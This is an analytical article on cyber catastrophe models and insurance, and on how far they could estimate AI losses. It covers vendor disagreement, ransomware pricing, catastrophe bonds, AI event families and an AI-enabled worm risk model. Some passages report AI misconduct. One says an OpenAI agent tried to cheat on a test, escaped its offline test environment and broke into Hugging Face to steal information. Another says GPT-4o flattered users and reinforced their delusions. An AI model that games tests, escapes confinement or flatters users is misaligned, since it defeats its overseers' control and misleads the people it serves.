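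Disagreement between the models depended most on a firm's annual revenue. It was greatest for firms with revenue below $5 million, for which data are scarce and modelers rely more on judgment. Above that level it was smaller and fairly constant. Cyence gave the highest losses for the smallest firms but relatively low ones for large firms, so the ranking of the models by loss depends on the size of the firms an insurer covers.

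Industry came second, with a little over half the importance of revenue. The models differed most on shops and restaurants, mainly because CyberCube expected large losses from fraud through payment processors. Cover for regulatory fines ranked third. Some differences came from the software rather than from views about attackers. Moody's RMS let users specify 16 kinds of cover, CyberCube seven and Cyence five. CyberCube also counted ransom payments as part of the cost of investigating an attack. Geography had less influence, although RMS divided the world into three regions for cloud outages while Cyence modeled individual US states.

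These findings explain the differences in average annual loss, which includes frequent, moderate events. They may not explain the gap at the 200-year return period, where assumptions about how far a single attack spreads could matter more than the revenue of small firms.

Guy Carpenter found that the models were gradually converging as more data became available, and CyberCube planned to separate out ransom payments in its next version. Estimates can still differ widely where modelers must choose their own assumptions. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that these assumptions can change loss estimates tenfold. The Microsoft estimates of November 2026 also suggest that large differences remain possible, although they came from several kinds of firm, not only model vendors.

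### The modelers' reply

In Johansmeyer's five anonymous interviews, modelers put part of the blame on their customers, the insurers, and all agreed that better data from them would improve the models. One said that insurers "sit on claims data, and they don't want to share it". Another complained, "I believe the models are being scapegoated." The interviewees also knew that their results differed. One described its estimates as "pretty thick in the tail", meaning that it gave high losses for rare events, while a competitor conceded that its figures might be lower than others'.

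Their complaint is reasonable but incomplete. A large insurer has a commercial reason to keep its claims data private, since the data helps it price better than its rivals. Some modelers also don't want to show customers how their products work. The vendor that won the most trust modeled only a narrow set of events and explained each step.

Some insurers now share more claims data. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the industry group CyberAcuView supplied data on 69,683 claims from incidents between 2019 and 2025 for a 2026 study by the telecommunications company Verizon. Half of the claims from large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. Such data can improve estimates of what an attack costs one firm, but they include no $20 billion event, so sharing them can't remove the main uncertainty about the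 most extreme losses.

### Did the ransomware surge expose bad pricing?

Ransomware attacks on individual firms multiplied in 2019 and 2020. US loss ratios rose to roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised prices. Critics see the high loss ratios as proof that insurers and their models had misjudged the risk. Attackers had found a more profitable method, and estimates were too low because they were based on older claims, mostly from data breaches.

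Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes more favorably that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk "fairly well". In 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, the loss ratio was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Even among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about the worst 5% paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017. Trout attributes the later surge in losses to COVID-19, which pushed employees into insecure remote work, and considers it a failure to foresee a pandemic.

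NotPetya is poor evidence that insurers priced cyber risk well, however, because most of its cost fell on property insurers. Judging by CyRiM's premium estimate for 2019, a $3 billion loss confined to cyber policies in 2017 would have used up around half of that year's premiums or more. Insurers hadn't priced the loss correctly, but their cyber policies mostly avoided it. The pandemic explanation is also only partly convincing, since ransomware was already increasing in 2019. The US loss ratio rose again to 53% in 2025, without a pandemic, although that is within the 40% to 60% that Trout considers a normal target.

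We can learn little about the tail from either side's evidence. The surge consisted of thousands of separate attacks, so it mainly tested the pricing of ordinary claims. Annual loss ratios are also too coarse to show whether insurers charge enough for a rare disaster. A $24 billion loss with a 0.5% annual chance adds $120 million to the average annual loss, which is less than 1% of the $13 billion in premiums that Georgiou assumes in a 2024 scenario model. Until such a loss happened, an insurer that ignored the risk would have almost the same loss ratio as one that priced it correctly.

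Trout acknowledges that insurers owe part of their profits to exclusions and to lower limits for catastrophic losses. The record therefore supports the narrower claim that insurers have kept their own losses affordable, partly by leaving more of the risk with their customers.

### How far investors trust the models

Catastrophe bonds are another kind of evidence, because their buyers can lose money if a model is wrong. Beazley's first cyber bonds were private deals, but by the end of 2023 insurers had sold three more to a wider group of investors: Long Walk Re, PoleStar Re and East Lane Re VII. Including other deals, investors' total cyber cover exceeded $1 billion at one point in 2023, according to Johansmeyer.

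That is a real but small commitment, equal to about 6% of even the lowest 1-in-200-year loss in Guy Carpenter's test. At least ten specialist fund managers had taken on some cyber risk, but many others stayed away. Johansmeyer and Mican found in a 2022 study that distrust of the models was one reason. Investors can also buy a bond without fully trusting a model. They may think the estimated chance of loss is too low and still find the yield high enough, or they may want a risk that is unrelated to hurricanes.

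The Microsoft outage didn't test the cyber catastrophe bonds. The investment manager Euler ILS Partners estimated an industry loss of $100 million to $1 billion, well below the level at which the bonds begin to pay (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*). Investors may never take on the most extreme part of the risk. In September 2026, the reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute described "extreme cyber accumulation" as beyond the private sector's capacity (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*).

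## Which parts of cyber modeling carry over to AI, and which do not?

The arithmetic of a catastrophe model works for any peril. If an insurer knew how often AI disasters of each size would happen, which customers they would reach and what its policies would pay, it could draw an exceedance curve for AI. Cyber modelers already have some of these inputs, mainly maps of the suppliers that firms share. They know much less about what firms do with AI, and nobody has enough data on past AI losses to estimate the frequencies.

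### Shared suppliers and their customers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Each company is a single point of failure, and a modeler can treat an outage at one of them much like a cloud outage. CyberCube's *Machine State of Mind* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026) describes how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after release, leaving customers without it until July 1. The cause was unusual, but a modeler would still estimate the loss from the number of customers, the length of the interruption and the revenue at stake.

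Most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider, which limits the damage from an outage. A backup is less useful when a model keeps running but behaves badly. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. The service never went down, so nothing would have triggered a switch to the backup.

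Some shared weaknesses don't belong to any one supplier, so a map of suppliers would not show them. For example, researchers have shown that malicious instructions can spread between AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision. A single court ruling could also make thousands of firms liable for the same kind of AI error.

Exposure data carry over poorly. A modeler can scan a company's systems from outside and find that it uses Anthropic's Claude, but Laux and colleagues point out that the scan can't easily show how the company uses it. One retailer may use Claude to draft advertisements, while another lets it approve refunds and pay suppliers. The scans would look the same, but a flaw in Claude could cost the second retailer far more.

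Insurers can ask their customers, but the answers soon go out of date. CyberCube therefore expects insurers to need regular data from inside the customer's network, with the customer's consent. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS considers this lack of information the most fundamental problem. Insurers can't check which models their customers run or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify such things. AI providers could supply some of the missing information because they can see how customers use their models. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with them.

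### Events without an attacker

CyberCube's cyber catalog starts each event with a threat actor. AI can cause a loss without one, even when it works as designed. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent tried to cheat on a test. It escaped its offline test environment through unknown software bugs and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the information it needed. Cyber policies often distinguish malicious acts from accidents, and this incident doesn't clearly fit either category.

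CyberCube proposes six families of AI events to cover the wider range of losses.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design or training of a model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | A model gives someone bad information | Deloitte's partial refund to Australia for a report with invented citations |
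| Automated decision failure | A model acts on a bad decision | The Hugging Face breach |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes injury or damage | A $243m verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | People use AI to attack or deceive | A fake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6m |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model or supplier fails | The withdrawal of Fable 5 |

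Most of these examples are large losses for one company, not accumulation events, in which many policyholders have claims at once. The last family is the clearest source of accumulation events, although an AI-enabled worm in the fifth family could also cause one. CyberCube gives no frequencies or loss estimates for any family, even though it subtitles the report a framework for "quantifying" AI risk. The families could serve as categories in an event catalog, but nobody has yet filled in the events.

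The report also includes a grid of the six families against types of insurance, from cyber and crime to property and car liability. CyberCube leaves it blank so that each insurer can mark what its policies cover, exclude or leave unclear. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills in a similar grid for 55 threats and 26 insurance products and exclusions. That grid is based on public materials, including product pages, so it shows what insurers say they cover rather than what they would pay.

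Some AI losses may fall outside both cyber and liability cover. The Insurance Business article *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* describes a chatbot that promises customers a warranty by mistake. Nobody has broken into the company's systems, so the loss does not meet the usual triggers for either type of policy.

Damage functions need even more work. For cyber attacks, they depend largely on how long an interruption lasts and how much it costs to restore computers. Suppose a flawed AI model helps 2,000 accounting firms prepare 500 tax returns each, gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs a client $5,000. The clients lose $50 million without any interruption. The loss depends on how soon someone notices the error, and the insured part depends on whether courts hold the accountants or the AI company responsible, but outage models include neither input.

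Swiss Re sees less need for new categories. In its view, AI is amplifying cyber risks that insurers already know, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026). Swiss Re was writing about the cyber market, and CyberCube largely agrees with it there. Their disagreement matters more for insurers that also sell professional, product or general liability cover.

### A worked case: AI-enabled worms

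In a model of computer worms that GovAI published in July 2026, Halstead and Righetti apply cyber methods to an AI risk. They estimate how much more damage would come from worms that destroy or lock data if AI made such worms easier to build.

The model concentrates on "elite exploits", attack code that works against more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker extensive control, and requires no action from the victim. Halstead and Righetti argue that writing such code is the main obstacle for most attackers. Part of their evidence is from April 2017, when a group leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. WannaCry and NotPetya used them within two months.

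The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch such a worm (capability) by the chance that at least one of them would if able (willingness). Invented figures for three of the classes show the calculation.

| Invented class | Willingness | Capability without AI | Capability with AI | Annual chance without AI | Annual chance with AI |
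|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hackers | 90% | 1% | 25% | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| Criminal groups | 50% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Leading states | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Without AI, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.991 × 0.975 × 0.970), or 6.3%. If we assume for simplicity that AI helps only the professional hackers, it raises that chance to 26.7%. If an attack would cost $20 billion, the expected damage rises from $1.3 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

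In its survey, GovAI asked experts and skilled forecasters to assume that anyone could download an AI model with no safeguards, and that this model enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Under these conditions, the risk model adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack.

Respondents to the survey also estimated the overall risk directly. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the same conditions. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

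These figures have a weak basis. GovAI recruited cybersecurity experts who were easy to reach. Eight answered the first round and only four answered the second. Halstead and Righetti supplied the risk model's damage estimates themselves, and such estimates vary even for past attacks. Their estimate for WannaCry was about $1 billion, a quarter of Cyence's figure. The risk model also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who could use the same AI to find and fix flaws.

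The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median expert had expected AI to reach the 25% threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The damage estimates could still be right, since they apply only if AI reaches the threshold. But an insurer also needs to know how likely AI is to reach it, and estimates of that likelihood changed within months of the survey.

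The estimated chance of a $10 billion attack is one point on an exceedance curve for economic losses. To convert it to a point on a curve for insured losses, a modeler would have to include which firms were affected and the terms of their policies. GovAI did not attempt this.

### What a missing frequency does

The median expert and the median forecaster in GovAI's survey gave risk estimates within a factor of about ten of each other. That may be close enough for a government to decide that the risk deserves attention, but the gap is too wide for an insurer to set a price. If the $40 billion event in the invented three-event catalog were an AI disaster, estimates of its annual frequency might range from 0.0002 to 0.02.

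| Frequency of the $40bn event | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | $0.23bn | $5bn |
| 0.002 | $0.30bn | $15bn |
| 0.02 | $1.02bn | $40bn |

When the frequency rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the average annual loss more than triples. A reinsurer that covers the part of any loss between $10 billion and $20 billion would expect to pay $240 million a year instead of $60 million.

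A proposal for AI catastrophe bonds shows how much can depend on one such number. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, suggests that AI developers use these bonds to insure themselves against an AI disaster. Developers with weaker safety practices would pay investors a higher yield. Reti has a commercial interest in the subject because Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that AI Frontiers' profile describes as focused on measuring AI risk.

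Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year. They add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The 2% expected loss doesn't come from a model, and the amount of cover depends directly on it. If the expected loss were 0.2%, the same formula would give a yield of 1% to 1.4%, and $50 million would support $3.6 billion to $5 billion of cover. If it were 20%, $50 million would support at most $50 million of cover. Even $5 billion is only a twentieth of the $100 billion that GovAI estimates for a worst-case worm.

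Reti and Weil expect the market to help find the right price. They argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible yield, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time, a drawback that Reti and Weil acknowledge. Trout and colleagues add that AI companies know far more about the risk than investors do, so someone would still have to pay for a costly assessment before issuing a bond.

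The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the payment might not match the actual harm.

The reinsurer Gen Re suggests a simpler approach, using policy limits to bound a loss even if its probability is unknown. An insurer with 1,000 AI policies of $10 million each can't lose more than $10 billion on them in a year, whether the disaster happens once in 50 years or once in 5,000. Trout and colleagues report that AI policies already typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars and may exclude large outages at AI providers.

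An insurer can use policy limits to work out how much capital would be enough, but not how much to charge. It must also count every policy that could pay, including older ones with silent cover for AI, which neither name nor exclude it. Limits also do not reduce the damage from the disaster itself.

### Is calibration the main obstacle?

Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, argues that the tools of cyber modeling "transfer with cosmetic changes" and that "the open problem is calibration". Because there is no adequate history of AI catastrophes, Gomes would calibrate a catastrophe model with data on cloud outages, software supply chain failures and faulty model updates.

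This is a reasonable claim about the mathematics, but Gomes applies it to a narrow problem, that of companies that sell AI subscriptions with usage caps and could face a sudden rise in costs from many customers at once. These companies can measure each customer's usage, but an insurer usually can't, so it would lack exposure data even if it knew how often every event occurs.

Schwarcz and Wolff raise a different objection in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), using cyber insurance as a warning for those who want insurers to make AI safer. They mainly argue that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce safety risks. They restated their case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) after California passed an AI law that relies on disclosure.

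A better catastrophe model would not fully resolve skeptics' doubts about whether insurers can reduce harm. An insurer might estimate its total losses correctly but still be unable to tell which customers are safer, and so have no basis for charging them less. The CSIS account of cyber insurance supports this concern. In a reply for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout thinks insurers could reduce harm considerably, but agrees with the skeptics that many conditions would have to be met.

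Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to what they describe as a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with Swiss Re's estimate of $16.4 billion for the whole world in 2026. In any case, growth in premiums shows that insurers can sell cover, not that they can price its worst losses correctly.

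### Nuclear power and terrorism

Insurers have had to cover other disasters with little history. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a US nuclear accident's costs, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest.

Trout and colleagues argue that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with "remarkable accuracy" despite very limited data, and they credit inspections and specialist engineers for this. But there have been so few severe accidents that this record is little evidence of how accurate the estimates were for the worst ones. Inspections might also work for leading AI developers, because there are only a handful of them, but an AI model changes much faster than a reactor.

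Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government require AI developers to buy cover for disasters too large for private insurers, for a fee that depends on risk. By contrast, the government's fee for nuclear operators varied with a reactor's maximum power output, so operators got no discount for running it more safely.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would encourage honest answers. Respondents would also predict what others will say, and the method would reward answers that prove more common than predicted. This could discourage developers from understating the danger. But honest experts can still be wrong, and a scoring method cannot replace the missing loss data needed to correct their estimates.

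*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) recommends the annual loss exercise in the US Treasury's terrorism insurance program as a template for AI. The Treasury describes an attack, and all but the smallest insurers in the program must estimate what they and the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and release malware against a large cloud provider, which takes up to 168 hours to recover. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated total losses exceeded $240 billion.

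The exercise makes insurers check a scenario against their own policies, then adds up the results across the market. That would help with AI, where silent cover could be spread over many kinds of insurance. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. But the exercise doesn't estimate how often an attack will happen, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes, unlike an attack on one set of buildings.

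The terrorism exercise could show how much insurers would owe after a particular AI disaster. The nuclear system sets in advance who pays when losses exceed what insurers can cover. Trout's survey would add a price based on expert judgment.

### Losses that nobody can claim

Human extinction would leave no one to make or pay an insurance claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so severe that compensation would not be feasible.

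A modeler could add human extinction to an event catalog and give it a frequency, but the insured loss would be meaningless. For an insurer whose policy limits total $10 billion, extinction and a disaster that cost its customers $20 billion would both appear as a $10 billion loss. If a developer made extinction less likely and the smaller disaster more likely by the same amount, the average annual loss would not change. A premium based on that average would give the developer no reason to prefer the safer choice.

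Insured losses also understate the harm from survivable disasters. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks destroyed about $56 billion in lives and property, in 2026 dollars, but cost the economy around $150 billion in total. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Other harms may never become claims, such as a loss of control over advanced AI systems that does no immediate damage to insured property.

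Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages against a developer when its AI system causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk of the larger loss. An insurer could model these awards as claims if the law allowed insurers to cover them. But to set the amount, a court would need an estimate of how likely the catastrophe had been.
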